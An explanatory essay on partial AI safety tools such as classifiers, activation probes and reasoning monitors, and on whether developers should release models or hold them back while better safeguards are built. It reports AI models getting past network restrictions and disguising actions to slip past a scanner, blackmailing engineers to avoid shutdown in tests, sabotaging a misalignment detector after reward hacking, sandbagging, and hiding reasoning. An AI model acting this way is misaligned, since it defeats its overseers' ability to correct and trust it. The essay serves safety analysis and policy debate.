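# Adopting partial safety tools at AI companies while better ones are developed

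## What an interim safety tool is and what developers must decide

Companies that build advanced AI models often have a new model nearly ready for release when their safeguard against its most dangerous uses catches much but not everything, and a better safeguard is months or years away. They must decide what to do with the partial safeguard and the model in the meantime.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all faced this decision in 2025, when their own tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that all three companies responded by adding protections, including real-time monitoring and controls on deployment. It also describes every current technique for managing AI risk as flawed.

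An interim safety tool is a safeguard that a company uses even though its makers know it is incomplete and expect to replace or improve it. A fuller solution is a better safeguard that is still being researched. For example, if a chatbot knows enough chemistry to help with a weapon, the company can add a classifier, a separate model that labels each request or answer as harmful or harmless and blocks the harmful ones. The classifier doesn't change the chatbot itself, which may well answer a harmful question that the classifier misses. The fuller solution would be a chatbot that reliably refuses, however the user phrases the question, along with evidence good enough to show this, but no developer has one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still cannot fully prevent their systems from helping with even well-known and plainly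 harmful acts.

OpenAI made a similar distinction when it released Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. In the system card (the safety document published with a release), quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company called the model's underlying alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour and added, "There is no substitute for this." It valued monitoring mainly for making misbehaviour more visible.

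### Four families of tool

The oldest approach is to train the model to refuse. Human evaluators rate the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated well. Developers then add adversarial training, in which they write attacks meant to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse them. The refusal behavior is built into the model, so it doesn't need a second system. But developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new kinds of failure.

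Classifiers are separate from the model they monitor, so a company can retrain one without changing the model. They can check what a user asks, what the model answers, or both. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues rated such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. Classifiers also use computing power, and one about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running that model, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers.

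Activation probes need much less computation. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, from which it computes the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In the simplest version, developers collect activations from harmful and harmless cases, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·h + b* is high when the activations *h* come from a harmful case and low when they come from a harmless one. The probe flags any case that scores above a chosen threshold. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. But a probe gives a score without an explanation, and developers fit it to the kinds of harm they already have examples of.

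Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a monitor, usually another model, to check the reasoning that recent models write out before they answer or act. The monitor looks for signs of deception or a harmful plan. This can expose an intention before the model acts on it, which a filter on final answers cannot do. However, the written reasoning does not always reliably show what the model is doing. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2026 that a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

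Developers rarely rely on one of these tools alone. Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which each slice covers the holes in the one before. The approach works to the extent that the safeguards have different weaknesses.

### Errors and coverage

A tool that sorts cases into harmful and harmless can flag a harmless case, which is a false positive, or let a harmful case through, which is a miss. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through. If a developer lowers the threshold for flagging a case, the miss rate falls but the false positive rate rises.

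Because harmful requests are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier has a miss rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 1%. The classifier catches 95 harmful requests but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the service blocks every flagged request, its safeguard will turn down nearly ten thousand harmless requests a day, a problem called over-refusal. Biology students and security engineers will encounter it more often than most people because their ordinary questions resemble dangerous ones.

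How many false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system in which activation probes make the first check. OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepted extra false alarms, which is reasonable when a flag leads only to a closer look by a second model. The company also sends the second model a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. This sample helps in estimating how many problems the probes miss, which is otherwise hard because nobody normally checks what a tool has passed. Each real problem found in the sample suggests about twenty in all the unflagged activity, assuming that the second model recognises the problems it is shown.

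Coverage is the share of a company's models, users and internal uses on which a tool runs, and neither error rate measures it. If harmful cases are spread evenly, the share the tool catches equals coverage multiplied by one minus the miss rate. The classifier above, running on 60% of requests, would then catch 57% of the harmful ones. In practice the spread is unlikely to be even, and the uncovered part may be the risky part. In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's research environments got past their restrictions and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had already been monitoring its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not applied that monitoring to every use and training run in which a model had tools.

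### The four choices

A company with a partial tool and a nearly finished model can use the tool and release the model. OpenAI did this with Astra. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was therefore the first model OpenAI placed at "Critical", the higher of the two danger levels in its safety framework (a company's published rules on which safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities). OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had.

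A company can also release the model to fewer people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists ways to do this: identity checks, limits on how much each customer can use, and release to one group at a time with monitoring for abuse. A smaller group of known users should contain fewer attackers, so the same miss rate does less damage. A company can also restrict access among its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks that the company had given to some employees. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

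The third choice is to hold the model, which may mean delaying its release or stopping work on it altogether. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Later in the year OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI spent the two-week pause improving its interim tools. It hardened its research environments, attacked them to test them, and extended its monitoring to more of its work. Holding a model until a fuller solution exists would take much longer.

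Finally, a company can hold the tool, leaving a partly effective safeguard switched off, perhaps because it would flag too many innocent people or because a better version seems close. Detectors of AI-written text are an obvious candidate, since a false positive can lead a teacher to accuse an honest student. The company still has to decide whether to release the model, with or without other safeguards in the tool's place. A middle course is shadow deployment, in which the company runs the tool on real traffic without letting it act, to see what it would have done. This provides evidence about the tool's errors but no protection in the meantime.

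A developer can make these choices separately for each capability and safety tool. For example, it can release a model to the public with a classifier on weapons questions and reserve the model's strongest hacking abilities for vetted security firms, while keeping a new probe in shadow deployment.

### Who decides

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, receives one report on what the model can do and another on its planned safeguards, including how well they work and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according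 to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The board can also reverse the leadership's decisions.

The advisory group has limited independence, because the company's leadership appoints its members and chair to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The standard the group applies is also open to interpretation. For a model at "High", the lower of the two danger levels, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. At "Critical", they must also do so during development. There is no numerical threshold for what is sufficient, so people who also answer for the company's products judge whether a partial tool is good enough.

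Other developers have made similar promises, but some are incomplete. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies. All twelve included safeguards for deployed models. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA promised safeguards but did not state when weak ones would stop a release.

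The promises are gaining some legal force. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose. The framework rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level OpenAI itself considers acceptable, unless the company adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

### Which tools are in use

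Developers have adopted some safety tools much more widely than others. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that developers used adversarial training on almost all of the most advanced models. Monitoring of deployed systems, including filters on inputs and outputs, was also widespread, and more developers were combining such filters with models trained to refuse. Developers made little use in production of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, or of formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model meets a safety condition. They also differed widely in which safeguards they applied and how much they disclosed about them.

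By December 2026 the finding on interpretability needed a qualification. In January, researchers published work on probes fit for production. In August, OpenAI described a monitoring system that starts with probes (activation classifiers) running on every token, a word or piece of a word, that the monitored model produces. The company required this system for training runs and tests in which its more capable models use tools. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the system in more detail. Probes were still the first layer, but the company sent its most advanced training runs and its internal coding traffic straight to a reviewing model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company monitored its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment that uses tools.

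At least one leading developer now routinely examines its models' internal activity using probes, the simplest interpretability tool. A probe can flag a suspicious pattern without anyone understanding how the model produced it. Researchers are still working toward a reliable account of a model's inner workings.

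## The case for using partial tools now and improving them in use

Most supporters of immediate adoption agree that partial safety tools are poor. They argue that better ones will take a long time to develop, and that developers will learn much of what they need to know only by using the tools they have.

### Early release and iteration

Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) compares AI with industries that have mature risk management. The American nuclear regulator quantifies the risk of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. Drug companies run trials that measure effects on health indicators chosen in advance. AI has no such limited set of risks to measure, and in 2024 the systems that worried people most did not exist yet. To assess the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, a developer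 would want to know which steps the model could speed up, for which weapons and for what kind of person, but there were no past incidents or statistics to work from. Karnofsky thought that solid answers might not be available until clearly dangerous models existed, when the danger might already be significant.

He estimated that mature risk management for AI could take decades, as it had elsewhere, and the argument depends on that estimate. We would lose fairly little by waiting two years for good methods, but if they are twenty years off, both those who would halt AI until the methods are ready and those who would leave it unregulated until then are asking for a very long wait.

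Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that companies develop safety practices the way they develop products, by releasing a rough version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. His main example was companies' safety frameworks, which he called if-then commitments. Google DeepMind had called its framework exploratory, and OpenAI had marked its own "Beta". Critics found these frameworks vague. Karnofsky largely agreed, but he thought the realistic alternative was no commitment.

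Karnofsky also warned companies not to confuse this approach with risk management in a mature industry. Early practices will often lack a good explanation or justification, and companies should expect to replace them. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its open questions and eventually resolves them. He found the companies slow by that measure, with few public revisions by the end of 2024. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

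His essay is about company rules, but the reasoning arguably fits tools better. A classifier running on real traffic produces evidence about its errors every day, if someone checks a sample of the traffic it lets through. A rule about what to do when a model becomes dangerous, however, may not be tested until a model becomes dangerous.

### Bumpers

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), the alignment researcher Sam Bowman applied similar reasoning to misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutters. Bowman thought models able to automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away. Developers would want to use them for safety research too, and a misaligned model could sabotage that work without anyone noticing.

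Ideally, developers would first have a science of alignment that let them predict whether a given way of training a model would succeed. Bowman expected this to take many years. He did not think anyone could count on having that long, given little regulation, strong competition and the large potential benefits. He also thought waiting would harm safety, because a company that is slow to trust its early systems loses their help in preparing for more powerful ones.

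Bowman therefore plans for the possibility that the first attempt at alignment may fail. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it, with current methods, to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. At several points during training, staff audit the model with many methods in parallel. They examine its internal activity with interpretability tools, try to provoke bad behaviour, and prompt it in ways that take it out of its usual role as an assistant. They also read its reasoning where it writes it out. Bowman wants about half a dozen such checks, built to a high standard and different enough that a model that evades one is likely to be caught by another.

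When a check flags a problem, the staff look for the cause. They might read training logs, test saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or run small experiments. The cause could be a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data. They then rewind training as far as needed, change the process and train again. Bowman wants them to fix the cause because training away the visible symptom could leave the problem in place and make it harder to see. If the model keeps failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and try to explain why alignment looks so hard. If the model passes the checks, the developer begins to release it and continues to monitor it. If a serious warning sign appears after release, the staff look for the cause again.

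The plan depends on two guesses, and Bowman says he is not certain of them. The first is that the loop will need only a reasonably small number of rounds to reach a model that sets off no warnings. The second is that this model will actually be aligned. He limits the claim to early systems, roughly as capable as a human expert.

Anthropic has since carried out part of this plan. Claude 4 was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training. The assessment found several problems, including that the models tended to take drastic actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The company concluded that its safety training had to improve, but did not know at first what was causing the failures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that remedies for the blackmail took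 several months to develop.

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI suspended a long-running model that some of its employees were using, which shows how using a model can add to what testing reveals. The model, which had disproved a famous geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, often kept looking for a way around a restriction, whereas OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and reported back.

In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the restrictions that should have kept it off the outside internet. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, an automated scanner blocked something the model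 was trying to do, and the model disguised the action so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time was not enough.

OpenAI built new tests from these incidents. It also found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to remember them better. Its new monitoring of whole sequences can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, though the company gave no rates. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Because OpenAI already knew about the situations it replayed, the results are better evidence that it fixed those problems than that the safeguards will catch new ones. OpenAI had seen no serious evasion in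 the several weeks since it restored access.

### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic put a tool from its work on reward hacking into production while researchers were still finding out how well it works. Reward hacking is when a model collects its reward in training without doing what the developers wanted, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that this cheating can spread into other behaviour.

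The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat. It also began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as reasoning about harmful goals and cooperating with imagined criminals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. After ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when programming.

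Inoculation prompting changes a model's training instructions so that they permit or even request cheating. Developers remove those instructions when they deploy the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) argue that a model that already cheats when told to can earn the reward without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. Consistent with this, they found that the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training tended to protect best. They tested the method only on models that learned from fixed examples, and it works only against bad behaviour that developers can name in advance.

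Anthropic's November experiment used reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the wording of the instructions from strict warnings against cheating to open encouragement, then measured misalignment on other tasks. Warnings produced far more misalignment than encouragement did. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to link cheating with deceit and sabotage. Encouragement is a partial remedy because it reduces the spread of misalignment to other tasks, but the model still cheats in training.

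Anthropic was already using the method to train its Claude models when it published the result. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, says the company used the method in its "highest-risk settings". For Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the method a backup to its efforts to find and repair training tasks that reward cheating and to monitor the training itself.

Outside tests of inoculation have given mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Their models learned to cheat reliably but became misaligned only sometimes, and inoculation brought no clear benefit. On two of their tests, models trained with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow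 Beliefs*, trained a larger model on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. The cheating spread into broader misalignment without inoculation, but inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

The second result deserves more weight because Jose and Stastny averaged five training runs for each condition. The institute's comparison used one run per prompt on a small model, in a setting with little misalignment to prevent. Neither team could test Anthropic's own training process.

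### Whether failures show themselves

Companies can learn from a partial tool's failures only if someone notices them. This was easy in OpenAI's case because the model wrote openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was bypassing the scanner. OpenAI would have learned less from a model that was more secretive about it.

Inoculation prompting may hide some of the misbehavior it appears to remove. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models could look aligned on standard tests but still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. They saw the same pattern with other remedies. When they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, under 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data.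 When they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, 22% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the data. These were small, artificial experiments, and the hidden misbehavior after inoculation was weaker, though still present, when the training was more like Anthropic's.

Advocates of early use can fairly reply that researchers noticed this flaw within months and began working on it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced the English training prompt with an invented word that users of the finished model cannot type. In one test, the old prompt brought back misaligned answers 32% of the time, and the new method cut this to 0.1%. The method also worked on reward hacking but failed against sycophancy and harassment. By their own analysis, it makes the bad behaviour inaccessible but does not remove it.

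Jose and Stastny report a more worrying case, in which they tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. When questioned, the model seemed to have absorbed the idea and held to it when challenged, so a developer who had only questioned the model would have judged the method a success. But after the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents.

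Companies can also miss their own mistakes. In about 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview, Anthropic exposed the model's private reasoning to the code that assigned rewards, which risked teaching the model to disguise that reasoning. The same error had affected two earlier models. Anthropic also found that inoculation had interfered with its training monitor. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks, but it let one through because an inoculation prompt had described that hack as permitted.

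Bowman argues that a model could not easily hide from every check at once. It would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or in the internal activity that researchers can read, and also tell real opportunities from staged ones. When he wrote, he knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But he points out that his method weakens its checks, because every time developers retrain a model until it passes, they select slightly for models that can pass while still misaligned. He thinks a handful of rounds might be enough to cause trouble with only two or three checks, while a full set of excellent checks might remain useful through thousands.

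Anthropic tries to limit this wear by keeping its main audits and monitors out of training. When one of them reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple test that reproduces it, then develop the fix on other data. Even so, the most worrying behaviour of early versions of Mythos Preview came to light during internal use, not in the company's tests. "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed," the company wrote of its decision to begin that use. After retraining the model, Anthropic concluded that it "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", a claim that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, quotes and examines. Later in 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents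 in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Whether failures can be undone

OpenAI quickly closed its model's public posting, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record entries credited the idea. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, also found the posting and built on it. The leak did no harm because it contained a better way to train a small model. If it had contained a password or instructions for a weapon, OpenAI would have closed the page too late. The Hugging Face incident showed that a failure during research can also reach outsiders.

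Advocates answer that developers should take small steps. OpenAI credits the limited, monitored trial with letting it find the problems and pause before more people had access. Bowman relies on catching misalignment before it does irreversible harm, and he expects his assumptions to start failing once models reason much better than human experts. Such models might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of. He hopes that by then earlier, trustworthy models will have helped to build better methods.

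This answer works better for misbehaving agents than for weapons. An agent that oversteps in a small trial usually leaves logs and damage that someone can repair. If a classifier misses one capable person asking about a pathogen, the developer may learn of it only after an attack. Karnofsky's argument supports using an imperfect safeguard, but it does not settle whether to release the model behind it. Before opening the model to everyone, a company can improve the classifier by paying people to attack it, running it in shadow deployment, or testing it with a small group of known users.

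### Whether developers act on what they find

OpenAI cut off its own staff's access to a valuable model, which is good evidence that a developer will sometimes act to its own disadvantage. The decision was easier than many will be, because the failures were obvious and the model was not yet a product. Developers have also gone ahead despite known problems. When tests of partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 showed reward hacking on coding tasks, Anthropic reduced it but failed to eliminate it, and judged the model worth releasing anyway.

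Leaving a problem alone can be the careful choice. Anthropic has deliberately not trained some unwanted behaviours, such as whistleblowing, out of its models because it had not studied their causes enough to trust a fix. However, people outside the company can't easily tell this restraint from neglect.

Karnofsky's test of how often a company revises its rules helps only a little. Anthropic does revise its safety framework, which was on its third version by April 2026. But Karnofsky noted that many of the changes in an earlier revision were meant to give the company more flexibility. Counting revisions doesn't show whether a company improved a rule through experience or loosened it because it was inconvenient.

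Bowman admits that many warning signs will be ambiguous. He would react when a sign leads well-informed experts to think that the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a real chance of being severely misaligned. But he says these judgements must take competition into account, and that a company has more reason to investigate deeply when it can be confident that others aren't already taking much greater risks. On this view, a company that believes it is in a race would investigate fewer of its warnings. Bowman also allows that alignment may be extremely slow and expensive, with each failed check forcing the developer to discard much of a costly training run. His plan would then work only if competitors and regulators left developers time to start again.

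## The case for holding back or restricting a model until its safeguards are shown to suffice

Someone who wants to hold models back can accept nearly all of the case for using partial safety tools early. They can agree that a company with a half-effective classifier should switch it on, sample what it lets through and improve it. But they think the company needs evidence that the tool is enough for the particular danger before it releases a model or continues a training run. Until it has that evidence, they would keep the model inside the company or give access only to people who are unlikely to abuse it.

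The main reason to hold a model back is that some harms can't be undone, such as helping the wrong person make a pathogen. Supporters also worry about companies judging their safeguards once a model is finished. The model earns nothing until it is released, so people who want to ship it will tend to see a tool that catches most attacks as good enough. A company will find it harder to lower a standard that it wrote down before anyone knew which product it would delay.

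Because tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards often give unclear results, much depends on who has the burden of proof. An unclear result allows release if a company may release a model unless someone demonstrates danger, but it delays release if the company must first demonstrate safety.

### If-then rules

Safety frameworks turn this position into rules that Karnofsky calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before developing or deploying it further. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI applies such rules to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It says each could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

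In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High level if it gives people with a basic technical background in a relevant field meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the engineering for a biological threat itself once connected to the right equipment. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. For Critical models, the company promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them in 2025, so it would have to work out the standard when it most wanted to continue.

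The framework also covers models that deliberately underperform on tests. If testers cannot get around this, OpenAI suggests assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do, so that doubt counts against release.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025 all the company's models were at ASL-2. Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and defended their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required defences suited to sophisticated attackers short of a state. A model needed these if it crossed a capability threshold or, as Anthropic explained when it activated ASL-3, if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

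Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 was capable enough to require ASL-3 protections, but it applied them anyway. They were ready because the company had started working on them when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). This early work allowed Anthropic to treat an unclear test result as a bad one and still release the model.

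Anthropic (2026) later credited the rule with making it build better tools. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed increasingly accurate classifiers for inputs and outputs, at what it called reasonable cost. Some other companies then built similar classifiers against biological weapons. Nobody can say how much of this Anthropic would have done without the rule, but engineers plausibly finish a safeguard sooner when a launch depends on it. If so, using partial tools and holding models back conflict less than they seem to, because a credible threat to hold a model back helps get the tools built.

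### Showing that a safeguard is enough

A high test score does not by itself show that a safeguard is enough, because someone still has to argue from the score that a particular release is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Suppose a company wants to give the public a chatbot that knows enough biology to help a novice make a weapon. The main claim of its safety case is that the release will not significantly raise the chance of an attack. To support this, it claims that its classifier stops nearly all the requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon, that the classifier runs on every route the public can use to reach the model, and that staff will notice any gap and close it in time. Its evidence is a red-teaming exercise in which paid attackers spent thousands of hours and rarely got a useful answer,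 records of where the classifier runs, and drills in which staff closed gaps within days.

The company must also explain why this evidence supports its claims. It might argue that the paid attackers were as skilled as real ones, and that building a weapon takes months, so a gap of a few days does little harm. A reviewer can challenge any of these steps. If all the paid attackers wrote in English, for instance, the company knows little about how well the classifier works in other languages. It then has to test the classifier in them, or claim less and release the model to fewer people.

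The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and some safety engineers think AI developers have borrowed the name without much of the practice. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object mainly that AI safety cases start too late. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly justify deploying a model that already exists, because testers could not find a serious problem with it. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made throughout its design. Engineers who worked this way on the chatbot example would ask whether the company could have trained the model differently so that it had less dangerous knowledge to guard.

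They also find arguments missing. One published template gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but omits the reasoning that should connect the two. Above all, they want a proper hazard analysis, in which the developer lists what could go wrong, assesses and controls each risk, and states how much risk is acceptable. Without one, a safety case can become what the profession calls "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

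Developers could easily act on parts of this criticism, such as by writing out the missing arguments and starting earlier. Other parts are harder to act on because, as Karnofsky described, AI lacks the track record of older industries. Developers often cannot predict how changing the training data will change the model's behaviour, so they will have to rely on testing more than an engineer would like.

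Someone can also sign a well-argued safety case without understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that writing a good case once proved that its writers understood the system. They think this is becoming less true as companies decide faster and let AI write more of the documents. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, in a form that others can test by asking them to explain, predict and challenge. They worked through the method for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on a decision-maker.

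### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

One reason was that the thresholds were much vaguer than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

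This uncertainty is a poor reason to drop a promise to pause, since the Opus 4 decision had shown how a company can act under uncertainty. Anthropic continued to apply safeguards in unclear cases, but complained that unclear results gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt others to join in, but this had mostly not happened.

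Anthropic had a better argument about the higher safety levels, which it had left largely undefined. Some of the protections it had in mind might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and calls it "currently not possible". A rule requiring such protection would amount to an indefinite halt. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

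Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that the world's risk depends on what all developers do together. If one pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

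The new policy therefore has two lists, one of what Anthropic will do regardless of what other developers do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ, for example, on new biological and chemical weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that each developer make a strong argument that its models will not significantly help anyone cause such harm, which probably means showing that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, along with advice to policymakers on detecting the threat. At this level, it no longer promises to meet the standard it recommends regardless of what other developers do.

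In exchange, Anthropic committed to publishing a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including any gap between its own measures and its recommendations to the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are meeting the same standard.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. But he preferred that it do this openly rather than silently, and thought it much better to change the policy now than just before a release that would have broken it.

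### OpenAI pauses and Anthropic does not

Six months later OpenAI had to apply its own rule. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

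Eleven days later, OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that followed the Hugging Face incident. It said that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the growing danger of training and testing models internally, and that it needed time to meet them. It kept its largest run on hold for longer so it could first train smaller models, check the safeguards on them and gather more evidence of alignment. The company said that meeting the new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety.

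OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It began a phased release two days later, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI published some of the evidence for its decision to pause the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs when its production safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but Astra still answered about one in twelve of the forbidden hacking requests,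 so it depends heavily on the classifiers around it. In simulations, the UK AI Security Institute also found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through other people's software, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

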